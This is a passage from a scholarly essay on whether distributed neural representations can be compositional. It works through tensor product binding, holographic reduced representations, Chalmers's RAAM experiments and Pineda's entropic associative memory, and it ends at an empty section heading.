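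Adding a vector to itself doesn't create a second token. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example star + star = 2 star, which is one pattern at twice the strength. This complication is common. Gayler counted about 130 tokens and 160 relations between them in Jackendoff's full analysis of that one short sentence, including its sounds and grammar.

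Some models mark roles by timing, so that the neurons for "John" fire at the same time as those for "giver". Van der Velde and de Kamps show that the same problem arises in "John gives Mary a book and Mary gives John a pen". John and Mary are each both a giver and a recipient, so the firing pattern would be the same if the book and the pen changed places.

If the brain stored several copies of each word, it would need them for the whole vocabulary, perhaps one copy of each word for every position in a sentence. A worse consequence, according to van der Velde and de Kamps, is that knowledge would be split between the copies. If a person learns from one sentence that cat₁ chases mice and from another that dogs bite cat₂, the two facts are about different kinds of animal. A computer can copy symbols freely because a string of bits has no connections to perception and action that would also have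 to be copied.

But representing the sentence requires only something different for each occurrence of the word, not two copies of it. Van der Velde and de Kamps propose a "blackboard" of temporary structures that stand for positions in a sentence, and two of these can link to the same permanent group of neurons for "star", much as two records in a computer can hold the same address. This is feasible but needs many neurons. Stewart and Eliasmith estimate about 800 million for a 50,000-word vocabulary, or 50 square centimetres of cortex, roughly the size of all the brain's language areas combined.

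Gayler stores everything on the same units but makes the two stars into different vectors before adding them. He grants that identical vectors must be stored in different places to be kept apart. So neither a single shared unit nor a plain sum can solve the problem of two, but a scheme with overlapping representations can if something distinguishes each occurrence.

### Memory that can be read and written

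Fodor and Pylyshyn also made an argument about the size of memory. One can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the connections that determine what it computes. They set this argument aside because it matters mainly if human thought is unlimited in principle, which connectionists denied. The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King later made memory the centre of the case in *Memory and the Computational Brain*.

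Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, claim that human and animal cognition needs a symbolic memory that is both read-write and addressable. In a read-write memory, storage is separate from processing, and what comes out is what went in. In an addressable memory, a process can find a particular item when it needs it. One example is the western scrub jay, which hides thousands of pieces of food and later retrieves them. A jay that hides some food and later learns that this kind perishes avoids digging it up.

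To do this, the bird must combine a new fact with records it made earlier. If each record keeps the type of food and its location as separate symbols, one procedure can go through the records and skip the spoiled items. If hiding food had only strengthened the bird's tendency to visit a place, the bird would have no record of what it hid there to combine with the new fact. Wiring up every useful combination in advance is hopeless for the same reason it was for sentences.

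The usual view in neuroscience is that memories are lasting changes in synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, accepts that if this is right, the brain has no physical symbols. Gallistel takes that as a reason to doubt the view and looks for the symbols in molecules inside the cells.

That is a lot to infer from behaviour. *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of the book, objects that most cognitive neuroscientists already believe in representations, and that nobody has shown that the known mechanisms are too weak. It also quotes Gallistel and King's argument that networks lack such a memory because neuroscientists have not yet found a plausible basis for one, which is an argument from present ignorance.

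Addressing doesn't require separate cells either. Nagle and colleagues consider a correlation matrix memory, a type of network from the 1970s that stores many pairs of patterns over the same connections. Presenting one member of a pair retrieves the other, so the cue serves as an address. The partner comes back unaltered only if the cues are orthogonal; otherwise there is crosstalk. We therefore have good reason to think that the jay's memory keeps what and where in a form it can recombine, but not that it stores each item in a separate place.

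### Is thought systematic, and does a classical architecture guarantee it?

Human thought may be less orderly than the argument assumes. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited working memory. People easily understand other sentences with clauses inside clauses, like the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, and they often do better on hard ones with more time or pencil and paper. Stewart and Eliasmith reply that errors increase gradually as sentences get harder, as one would expect if the representations themselves were imprecise. A classical theory can accommodate this only by adding an account of the resources that run short.

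*Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture* considers modus tollens, the rule of logic by which "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is not wet" together imply that it did not rain. The paper argues that people's abilities with this rule don't come in the groups that a classical architecture would produce. More generally, it argues that whether such an architecture entails systematicity depends on how one defines systematicity precisely.

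The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa grants that thought is systematic but questions whether either classical or connectionist theories have explained it. In *The Systematicity of Cognitive Representations*, a chapter of a 2003 book, he argues that both fall short of Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard because they rely on ad hoc hypotheses. For example, a classical machine can run a grammar with two classes of noun, one for subjects and one for objects, in which "John" belongs only to the first and "Mary" only to the second. The machine's sentences have constituents and its processes respond to them, yet it can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". To rule out such machines, the classicist has to add that the mind's grammar is not like this, just as the connectionist has to add that the nodes come in matching pairs.

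Astronomy offers an example of a better explanation. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun in the sky. If they circle the sun inside the earth's orbit, they must always appear near it. If they circle the earth, an astronomer has to add a special assumption to keep them in line with the sun. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents to explain systematicity without such an assumption, but constituents alone still allow the lopsided grammar.

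A classicist can appeal to simplicity. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* treats the arguments as inferences to the best explanation, which favor the simpler and less ad hoc account. A grammar with one class of nouns is simpler than one with two, and a single assumption about it covers every noun and verb, whereas a network with one node per thought needs a new assumption for each pair of sentences. The appeal to simplicity preserves much of the argument's force against the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. It has less force against a network that builds its representations by a general operation, or one that reliably learns to treat familiar words alike in new positions. Experiments can test whether trained networks learn to do this.

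## Vectors from which the parts can be recovered

Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to contain tokens of its parts. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that composition needs only a reliable way to build the whole from its parts and to recover the parts from the whole.

Van Gelder holds that grammar determines the constituents of an expression. The rules that make P a constituent of "not P" don't determine how either is written. A scheme can therefore be functionally compositional without placing tokens of the parts in the whole, as long as its processes for building and decomposing expressions are general and reliable.

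Van Gelder's example of a scheme that is only functionally compositional uses Gödel numbers, which code formulas as whole numbers. Suppose the code for "not" is 3 and the code for P is 5. To code "not P", we raise the first prime number to the power 3 and the second to the power 5, then multiply the results, which gives 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but both codes can be recovered from the number because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Their order can be recovered too, since the reverse order would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864.

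Factorisation is general because it works on formulas that nobody has coded before. If we instead numbered formulas arbitrarily and kept a list of which number stands for which formula, every new formula would need a new entry.

Gödel numbers become too large to use in practice, and van Gelder admitted that designing good processes without concatenation is a hard engineering problem. His point was that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He cited working examples, including the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky had developed in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

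### Tensor product representations

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) starts by describing a structure as a set of fillers in roles. The string "aba", for example, has "a" in first position, "b" in second position and "a" in third. The roles specify the order of the letters, so we can list these three facts in any order.

Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role and arrange the results in a grid, or matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. This grid is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

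s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

Take cats = (1, 1), dogs = (1, −1), subject = (0.6, 0.8) and object = (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" is

```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object       sum

 0.6   0.8          0.8  −0.6          1.4   0.2
 0.6   0.8     +   −0.8   0.6     =   −0.2   1.4
```

Both words contribute to all four cells. To find out who is chasing, we multiply the matrix by the subject vector, which means multiplying the two numbers in each row by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding:

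1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1
−0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (1, 1), which is exactly "cats". Multiplying by the object vector gives (1, −1), which is exactly "dogs".

This works because multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f times the dot product r · u. The subject vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the object vector, so multiplying by it keeps "cats" and removes "dogs". The sentence "dogs chase cats" has a different matrix, with rows (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), whereas a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both sentences.

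### Separate registers as a special case

Suppose we choose subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1) instead. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" becomes

```
1   1
1  −1
```

Now the first column is "cats" and the second is "dogs". Each role has its own cells, so neither word affects the other's, as in the scheme with one group of units for the agent and another for the patient. Smolensky calls this a role register representation. If each filler also has its own single unit within each register, the code is purely local. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had this kind of input, with a pool of units for each of seven letter positions and one unit per letter in each pool.

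Separate registers and the overlapping version use the same equation and differ only in the choice of role vectors. Smolensky proves that recovery is exact if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be orthogonal. For example, let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Reading the subject with its own vector gives cats + 0.6 dogs = (1.6, 0.4) instead of cats = (1, 1). But the vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the subject and 0 with the object, so multiplying by it returns (1, 1). Linearly independent roles always have unbinding vectors like this one, and Smolensky shows how a network can learn them.

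Disjoint memory is therefore sufficient for exact recovery but not necessary. Smolensky also shows that in a linear network, where each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity, the local, register and overlapping versions behave essentially the same way, because a change of coordinates converts one into another.

The versions behave differently when a cell fails. If the top left cell reads 0, the register version loses half of "cats" but keeps "dogs" intact. In the overlapping version, the subject now reads (0.16, 1) and the object (−0.12, −1), so both words are damaged. The versions also learn differently, and they are not equivalent in networks with nonlinear units, which include nearly all modern networks.

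We can edit one part even when the parts share memory. To replace "dogs" with "cats" as the object, we add (cats − dogs) ⊗ object to the matrix. This changes its second row from (−0.2, 1.4) to (1.4, 0.2), and we still recover (1, 1) as the subject. But we have to know that the old object was "dogs" to subtract it, whereas if the object had its own memory location, we could overwrite it without knowing what was there.

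### What happens when there are too many roles

The verb needs a role too. In two dimensions, any third role vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for the subject and object roles, so the three role vectors are not independent.

Suppose we return to the overlapping roles and add verb = (1, 0), with chase = (0, 1) as its filler. This verb vector equals 0.6 times the subject vector plus 0.8 times the object vector. Binding "chase" to it therefore has exactly the same effect as adding 0.6 of "chase" to the subject and 0.8 of "chase" to the object. If we read each role with its own vector, we get:

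| Role | Correct filler | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1, 1) | (1, 1.6) |
| Object | (1, −1) | (1, −0.2) |
| Verb | (0, 1) | (1.4, 0.8) |

The vector recovered for the verb is about 15 degrees from "cats" and 60 degrees from "chase", so a system that picked the nearest word would identify the verb as "cats". A better method of unbinding could not prevent this in general, because the same matrix also represents a structure that has no verb and whose subject and object are slightly odd words.

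Adding a third dimension allows the three roles to be orthogonal again. Smolensky also considers roles that point in random directions, which are rarely exactly orthogonal. The average size of the dot product between two of them falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, and is about 0.025 in a thousand dimensions. A set of registers has to leave out any item for which it has no register. A tensor product memory has no fixed number of slots, so it can accept another binding, with slightly more crosstalk in all its readings. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

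### Repeated words and nested sentences

Roles also solve the problem of two, where one pattern has to occur twice in the same representation. Editing the matrix above turned "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase cats", whose rows are both (1.4, 0.2). Reading out either the subject or the object gives (1, 1), the vector for "cats". The two occurrences share this vector but are different grids, cats ⊗ subject and cats ⊗ object. Jackendoff's little star and big star also need two roles, to match each adjective with the right star.

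These roles have to be specific enough to show which parts belong together. Storing "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" in one matrix with only the roles of agent, verb and patient brings back the confusion about who loves whom that Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out. Smolensky notes the same problem with strings: storing "ab" and "cd" together by position gives the same result as storing "ad" and "cb".

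One solution is to treat a whole sentence as a filler. If s₁ is the matrix for "John loves Mary" and s₂ the matrix for "Bill hates Sally", then

s₁ ⊗ effect + s₂ ⊗ cause

represents "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally". Exchanging s₁ and s₂ gives the sentence with the causation reversed. To find out who hates Sally, a system first unbinds the cause and then unbinds the agent from the result.

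The representation grows with each level of nesting. With 100 numbers for a word and 10 for a role, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence made of sentences takes 10,000, and the next level takes 100,000. This growth depends on the depth of nesting, not the number of possible thoughts, so it is much less severe than if each proposition had its own neurons. It is still awkward for a brain or program with a fixed number of units.

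Multiplication has another cost. The dot product of two bindings is the product of two smaller dot products:

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ q) = (f · g)(r · q).

If the subject and object roles are orthogonal, the second factor is zero, so a process that reads the cells directly finds nothing in common between cats as subjects and cats as objects. What it learns about "cats" in one role doesn't help in the other. Roles that partly overlap would let some learning carry over, but they have to be unbound with more care. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. Their conclusion seems too strong for a system that unbinds a word before learning about it, because unbinding returns the same vector for "cats" from either role.

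### Holographic reduced representations

In the early 1990s Tony Plate, a student of Hinton's, found a way to stop the growth. In Plate's holographic reduced representations, the binding of two lists of n numbers is another list of n numbers. The operation is circular convolution. For lists of three, with places numbered from 0, it is

c₀ = f₀r₀ + f₁r₂ + f₂r₁
c₁ = f₀r₁ + f₁r₀ + f₂r₂
c₂ = f₀r₂ + f₁r₁ + f₂r₀

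Circular convolution compresses the tensor product f ⊗ r by adding its nine products in groups, with each product appearing in exactly one group. In general, c_j is the sum of f_k r_(j−k) over all k, where the subscripts wrap around at the ends of the list.

The simplest roles only rotate the filler. With lists of four, binding to (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves a filler as it was, while binding to (0, 1, 0, 0) moves each number one place to the right and brings the last one round to the front. Let these be the subject and object roles, and let cats = (1, 1, 1, −1) and dogs = (1, 1, −1, −1). Then "cats chase dogs" is

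(1, 1, 1, −1) + (−1, 1, 1, −1) = (0, 2, 2, −2).

To read the object, we rotate the sum one place back to the left, which gives (2, 2, −2, 0). This is "dogs" plus a rotated copy of "cats", which acts as noise. Its dot product is 6 with "dogs" and 2 with "cats", so "dogs" is the better match. To read the subject, we use the sum without rotating it. Its dot product is 6 with "cats" and 2 with "dogs", so "cats" is the better match.

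A clean-up memory chooses the best match. It stores every known word and replaces a noisy reading with the nearest one. This memory is essential here because compressing n² products into n numbers inevitably loses information, whereas tensor products don't need one when the roles are independent.

Four numbers are too few for this to be dependable. "Dogs chase cats" comes out as (0, 2, 0, 0), which matches both words equally well. Plate's method uses lists of random numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, because two long random lists are almost always close to orthogonal. A scrambled copy of "cats" then resembles no particular word, so the right answer is easy to pick out. The roles are usually random lists too. To unbind a role, we reverse the order of all its numbers except the first, then convolve the result with the sum. This undoes the binding only approximately, so it adds more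 noise.

A sentence in this scheme is the same size as a word, so it can fill a role in a larger sentence without increasing the memory needed. But noise builds up with each level of nesting unless the clean-up memory also stores the inner sentence and can restore it when the larger one is decoded.

Defenders of separate symbols can point out that the clean-up memory has to keep the words of the vocabulary distinct. This resembles the earlier point that "kitten" and "ten" can share memory only because each has its own address. But the clean-up memory needs just one record per word, however many sentences the word occurs in, and the sentences themselves have no separate place for any word. Holographic representations are therefore functionally compositional in van Gelder's sense, as long as the vectors are long enough to make recovery reliable.

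### Changing a sentence without taking it apart

In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), Chalmers argues against fellow connectionists that a network that always decomposed its representations before using them, for example by unpacking a sentence into separate words, would in effect be running a classical symbol system. The vector for a sentence would then be little more than a compressed copy of its words.

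Tensor products avoid this for many operations. Suppose we want to exchange the subject and object of any sentence. The matrix that does this is subject ⊗ object + object ⊗ subject, which for the roles in our example is

```
0.96   0.28
0.28  −0.96
```

Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by this one gives rows (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), which is the matrix for "dogs chase cats". The same multiplication works for any two fillers, including ones new to the system, and the pattern for "cats" or "dogs" never appears on its own. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, proves more generally that each operation in a whole class of operations on symbol trees reduces to a single linear transformation of the vectors. The class includes any sequence of steps that take trees apart, build new ones and replace symbols.

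Chalmers tested whether a network could learn such an operation from examples. The network had to turn active sentences such as "John loves Michael" into passives such as "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object could each be filled in five ways, which made 125 active sentences and 125 matching passives.

Chalmers first turned the sentences into vectors using a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1992), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, describe how a RAAM encodes trees and lists of different sizes as patterns of one fixed length. Chalmers's version had 39 input units, 13 middle units and 39 output units. It took in three patterns of 13 numbers side by side, and training adjusted the connections until it produced the same three as output. Since everything had to pass through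 the 13 middle units, their activity had to carry enough information to rebuild all three patterns. After training, the first half of the network served as an encoder and the second half as a decoder. The code for a phrase was as long as the pattern for a word, so it could go back into the encoder as part of a larger phrase.

Chalmers trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences until it could decode every one. He then used 75 randomly chosen pairs to train a second network, with three layers of 13 units, to convert codes of active sentences into codes of their passive forms. Its outputs for the other 50 active sentences all decoded to the correct passive. Conversion from passive to active was also 100% correct on new sentences, where a network that had only memorised its training pairs would have done no better than chance.

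The test was easier than the perfect score suggests. The encoder had already trained on the 50 test sentences, so they were new only to the second network. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, Chalmers had found that the RAAM generalised poorly when it trained on only a sample of the sentences. The follow-up attributes this to the patterns Chalmers chose for the words and reports 100% generalisation on the original sentences with other patterns. The second network had also almost certainly seen every name as both subject and object, because each word occurred in each of its positions in 25 of the 125 active sentences, and a random 75 would contain about 15 of these.

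Chalmers did not offer the network as a model of learning, and acknowledged that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. He wanted to show that a network could respond to sentence structure without first extracting the words. The 50 correct answers are good evidence that it responded to structure, but weaker evidence that it did so without extracting the words. The second network had a middle layer of its own, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether that layer partly separated them. The matrix that exchanges subject and object is a clearer example, because we can see every step of what it does.

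Chalmers also traced Fodor and Pylyshyn's mistake to extending their argument from single nodes to patterns over many units. If this step were valid, Chalmers argued, it would show that no network could compose meanings, even one that implemented a Turing machine, and Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that such a network was possible. In the networks they considered, each concept has a fixed place or pattern, whereas in a tensor product the contribution of "cats" to the cells varies with its role. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defends Fodor and Pylyshyn against this and other criticisms, but concludes that their argument fails for a different reason.

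### Whether recoverable parts can cause anything

In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky. They applied the condition that a constituent occurs whenever the whole does. When a network represents "cats chase dogs" by the four numbers 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.4, the pattern (1, 1) is not active. It would become active if some process multiplied the matrix by the subject vector, but until then it is, in their term, only imaginary. They argued that it therefore can't help cause what the network does next.

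The example offers some support for this. The same four numbers are also the sum of (1.4, −0.2) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.4) ⊗ (0, 1), which would be two different words in two different roles. Nothing in the matrix makes "cats" and "dogs" the correct analysis rather than this other pair. That depends only on the processes that write and read the matrix. A classicist can say that a token of "cats" on a tape has no such alternative analysis, but we have seen that a string like 010 also needs a reader to determine its words.

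Smolensky replied that constituents don't have to be the things a computation operates on. According to the 2012 paper, the processes operate on the activity of individual neurons, which have no conceptual meaning, and not on the meaningful patterns themselves. The causes are all at the level of the neurons, but we need a higher-level description, which includes the constituents, to explain why this activity computes a sensible function. For example, we could use a list of multiplications and additions to show how the matrix above turned one set of four numbers into another, but to explain why it reverses every sentence, we have to mention subjects and objects.

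Neither critic accepted this. McLaughlin (1997) replied in part to Smolensky's defence in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, described Smolensky's proposal as vectors that encode classical trees and argued that it still did not work.

Smolensky has the better case on causation. If the subject had been "dogs" instead of "cats", the four numbers would have been different, and so would everything the network did with them. The subject therefore makes a difference to what happens next, which is the ordinary test for a cause. Similarly, a radio aerial carries a single current that is the sum of the signals from many stations. No station has its own stretch of wire, but a tuned receiver responds to one of them, and that station's broadcast causes the sound.

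The register version of the scheme makes the objection even harder to maintain. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the pattern (1, 1) is present in the first column, so by Fodor and McLaughlin's standard it can be a cause. Rotating the roles removes the pattern from that column, but a linear network using the rotated roles gives the same answers to the same questions. If the token's presence explained the first network's success, something else would have to explain the second's. It is simpler to suppose that both succeed because the roles are independent and later processes read them correctly.

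A classicist could agree and say that both networks implement the same symbol system. This reply returns to the earlier dilemma and gives up the requirement that constituents be physically present. Van Gelder warned classicists against this concession because they had always explained thinking by the causal role of actual symbol tokens. The reply also fits poorly with the one-step exchange of subject and object. A classical program would copy one word to a temporary place, move the other, and then put the first where the other had been, but no stage of the multiplication corresponds to any of these steps.

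Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated their objection that connectionists can build a systematic network but can't explain why it should be a law that minds are systematic. They granted that Smolensky could build a network that pairs "a loves b" with "b loves a", but argued that he could just as easily build one that pairs it with "the last of the Mohicans".

Chalmers replied that the human brain would also lose its systematicity if someone wired it differently, but systematicity can still be a law about brains as they are. Connectionists need to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and to explain how normal development produces that property. Chalmers thought they had identified the property but had not explained how it develops.

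Tensor products can bind any filler to any role, so a system that can bind "cats" to the subject and "dogs" to the object can also do the reverse, unless a designer adds something to prevent it. A network doesn't have to use tensor products, but as Aizawa's criticism showed, a classical machine doesn't have to use a grammar with a single class of nouns either, so the two sides are about even on this point.

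## Superposition as a computing format of its own

Van Gelder and Smolensky defended overlapping representations by showing that general operations can recover the parts. Pineda, who ties compositionality to a determinate format, accepts that overlaying basic words is not composition but proposes to compute that way anyway. In his view, an indeterminate format can generalise without training and act on its whole memory at once, though it loses some information.

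### Functions as marks in a table

Pineda's extended Turing machine has two grids of cells in place of a tape. One grid is for input and output, and the other is the memory, which is inside the machine's control unit. Every cell has its own scanner, so the machine can process a whole grid in one step.

The basic words of this format are functions, which assign values to arguments. Each column of the grid stands for an argument and each row for a value. With four columns and seven rows, the function 1247 has a mark in row 1 of the first column, row 2 of the second, row 4 of the third and row 7 of the fourth. To evaluate a function, the machine finds the mark in the argument's column. The same procedure works for every function, so none needs its own program.

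Pineda's first operation, abstraction, overlays two functions. A cell of the result has a mark if either function has one there. Overlaying 1247 and 2645 gives

```
       a₁  a₂  a₃  a₄
  7    .   .   .   X
  6    .   X   .   .
  5    .   .   .   X
  4    .   .   X   .
  3    .   .   .   .
  2    X   X   .   .
  1    X   .   .   .
```

The functions agree only on the third argument, where the table has a single mark. If we drew them as two lines on a graph, they would cross at this point, so we can solve the pair of equations from the table without any algebra.

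The next operation tests whether the memory contains a given function by checking whether all of the function's marks are in the table. The first, second and fourth columns each have two marks and the third has one, so 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 functions pass. Two of these are the stored functions, 1247 and 2645. The other six, 1245, 1645, 1647, 2245, 2247 and 2647, pass although nobody stored them.

Pineda measures this indeterminacy with an entropy. If column i has vᵢ marks and there are n columns, the entropy is

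e = (1/n)(log₂ v₁ + log₂ v₂ + … + log₂ vₙ),

where an empty column counts as having one mark. Here e = (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A table that holds a single function has an entropy of zero. The number of functions in a table is always 2 to the power en, as Pineda and Morales (2023), in *Imagery in the entropic associative memory*, point out, and in this case 2³ = 8.

Pineda later named this approach relational-indeterminate computing. Its basic object is a relation, which can assign several values to one argument. The machine evaluates a relation by picking one of those values at random. A function is the special case in which each argument has at most one value.

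### Generalisation or false memory

Pineda calls the six extra functions "information enrichment" and compares them to what a learner infers from examples. Each takes all its values from the two stored functions, so it resembles them. If the columns stand for features of handwriting, such as slant and loop size, a memory that has stored two sevens will also accept a seven with the slant of one and the loop of the other. The memory does this without training or a measure of similarity.

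A defender of determinate symbols would call the extra functions false memories. If the columns stand for agent, verb and patient, and we store "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase squirrels", the table also contains "cats chase squirrels" and "dogs chase mice", and its test gives the same answer for these as for the stored facts. Smolensky's strings "ab" and "cd" had the same problem, and psychologists call a similar error in vision an illusory conjunction. Systematicity requires that someone who can think the two stored thoughts can also think the other two, but not that they remember all four as facts.

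Which description fits depends on what the table holds. If features vary more or less independently, as slant and loop size might, most recombinations are possible objects and accepting them is useful. But most recombinations are errors when the table records specific combinations, such as who chased whom or which customer has which bank balance.

Pineda and Morales acknowledge that nothing in the table distinguishes stored functions from the other functions it contains, and that these others may cause false memories. *Entropic associative memory for manuscript symbols*, a 2022 study from Pineda's group, presents this kind of reconstruction as closer to human remembering than "photographic" recall. That may make the table a better model of human memory, which is also fallible, but the errors are just as much of a problem for a system that has to recall facts accurately.

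### Taking a function out again

Pineda's third operation, reduction, is meant to remove a function while changing the rest of the table as little as possible. It first checks that the table contains the function. Then it erases the function's mark in each column, unless that is the column's only mark. A lone mark stays because another function may depend on it.

Removing 1247 from the table above works. The rule erases the 1, the 2 and the 7 from their columns and leaves the 4, so exactly 2645 remains. But Pineda shows that removal doesn't always work. In a one-column table with marks at 2 and 4, adding the function 2 changes nothing, since its mark is already there. Extracting 2 then leaves only 4, so adding a function and taking it out again has destroyed part of the original content.

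Storing more functions can make the damage worse. If we also store 1613 in the larger table and then extract 1247, the first three columns keep the marks 2, 6, and 1, and the last keeps both 3 and 5. The table has lost both 2645 and 1613, and contains only 2613 and 2615, which we never stored.

Some of this loss occurs because a mark doesn't show how many times a cell has been used. In a later version of the memory, each cell holds a number, and storing a function adds one to each of its cells. If 1247 had been stored, subtracting one from each of its cells would restore the earlier table exactly. But the counts don't show which functions were stored, because storing 1247 and 2645 produces the same counts as storing 1645 and 2247.

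### Precision against expressiveness

Pineda sees a general trade-off between determinate and indeterminate formats. A determinate format is precise, but broad generalisations take a lot of computation, because reasoning in a symbolic language tends to get harder as the language becomes more expressive. An indeterminate format can hold a broad class in one table and test membership in a few parallel steps, but it loses information.

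The Turing machine is at one end of this trade-off, with an entropy of zero. At the other end, a table with a mark in every cell accepts everything, so it stores nothing specific. Pineda expects the best compromise to be between these extremes and suggests that brains may work there. He claims only that the extended machine computes in a different way, not that it can compute anything a Turing machine can't.

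### The experiments with handwritten digits

Pineda tested the format in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. A neural network converted each image into 625 numbers, which became the columns of a table. The numbers could vary continuously, so Pineda quantised them, rounding each to one of a fixed number of levels. The levels became the rows, and he tried from 1 to 512 of them.

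Pineda overlaid all the training images of each digit in that digit's own table, or register. A register accepted a test image if it contained all the image's marks. Precision is the share of accepted images that belong in the register, and recall is the share of the images belonging there that it accepts. With one level, every image looks the same, so recall is perfect and precision is very poor. With very many levels, recall falls because new images rarely match the stored marks everywhere.

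Pineda then overlaid two digits in each register, such as 0 with 5 and 1 with 6. The best compromises were:

| Digits per register | Levels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| One | 8 | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Two | 4 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| Two | 8 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Two | 16 | 0.989 | 0.979 |

At four levels, sharing registers halves the number of cells and lowers precision only slightly. But a register shared by two digits needs 16 levels to match the result for one digit at eight levels, which cancels the reduction in cells. When a shared register accepts an image, it's also unclear which of the two digits the image is.

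The entropy helps explain how the memory can accept so many new images and still be precise. A two-digit register with four levels had an entropy of 0.822, so it contained about 2⁵¹⁴ functions, although Pineda had stored only about 12,000 images in it. Those 2⁵¹⁴ functions are still a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁵⁰ possible in a table of that size.

These scores owe much to the neural network. It had already learned to classify digits, so the 625 numbers it sent to the memory distinguished them well. Pineda acknowledges that the network's own final layers recognised digits about as well as the memory did. He argues that the memory is still useful because it keeps storage separate from classification, and one can add to it directly without retraining.

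Recognising an image is also easier than retrieving one. In *An Entropic Associative Memory*, Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2020) represented each digit by 64 features. The memory constructed an image from a cue by choosing a mark at random in each column, with marks near the cue's more likely to be chosen. The results resembled the cue when the register held only 1% or 2% of the images set aside for storage, but the memory then failed to recognise most new digits. As the entropy rose, the retrieved images changed from near copies to loosely related images and then to noise. The journal version, *An entropic associative memory* (2021), reports good resemblance at moderate entropy as well.

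### What the group has found since

Later studies put every class of object into one register and used harder material. In *Entropic associative memory for real world images*, Hernández, Morales and Pineda (2024) stored 12,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection. Their best table had 1,024 columns and 16 rows. When they cued it with a new photograph, the retrieved image had the right class 66.97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. IIMAS, Pineda's institute in Mexico City, lists a 2026 journal paper on the same task.

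This score is a weaker measure of memory than it seems, because Hernández and colleagues kept the random choices so close to the cue that, as they note, the memory most likely returned the cue itself. The score therefore depends mainly on whether the memory accepts the cue and whether a separate classifier can identify it. When they allowed choices further from the cue, the images soon became hard to interpret, and when they used each retrieved image as the next cue, the images were all noise by the sixth step. Many of the functions that nobody stored are therefore not useful generalisations.

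Hernández and colleagues also report that the register compresses 36 megabytes of photographs into 32 kilobytes. That is less than three bytes per photograph, far too little to reproduce each one. The register holds statistics about the whole collection, and the cue has to supply most of the detail.

*Entropic Hetero-Associative Memory* (Morales and Pineda, 2024) covers a task closer to binding. The memory stores pairs of images, a handwritten digit with a handwritten letter, so that either can retrieve the other. Its table has four dimensions, with a cell for each combination of a digit feature, its value, a letter feature and its value. The table is in effect a tensor product of the digit's table with the letter's, and presenting a digit unbinds the letters stored with it.

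The unbinding returns a table in which many letters overlap, with no second cue to pick one out. Morales and Pineda call this the missing cue problem, which also gives the 2025 journal version its title, *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval*. Choosing marks at random produced the right kind of letter with a precision of 44% and a recall of 40%. Generating 128 candidates and keeping the one that best retrieved the original digit raised these figures to 58% and 53%. A further search to improve the candidates brought both to about 59%, but increased the time for a round of testing from three minutes to 12.8 hours.

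A clean-up memory like Plate's could correct such noisy results, but Pineda's system keeps no list of known items, because they are no longer separately identifiable once stored in the table. The search partly compensates for this, but it reduces the speed that was supposed to be the format's advantage.

In *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory*, Rivera, Castellanos and Morales (2025) automatically tuned the memory's settings to balance precision against recall. This improved recognition of digits, letters and the sounds of Mexican Spanish, with the largest gains for speech.

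### Is simulated overlap real overlap?

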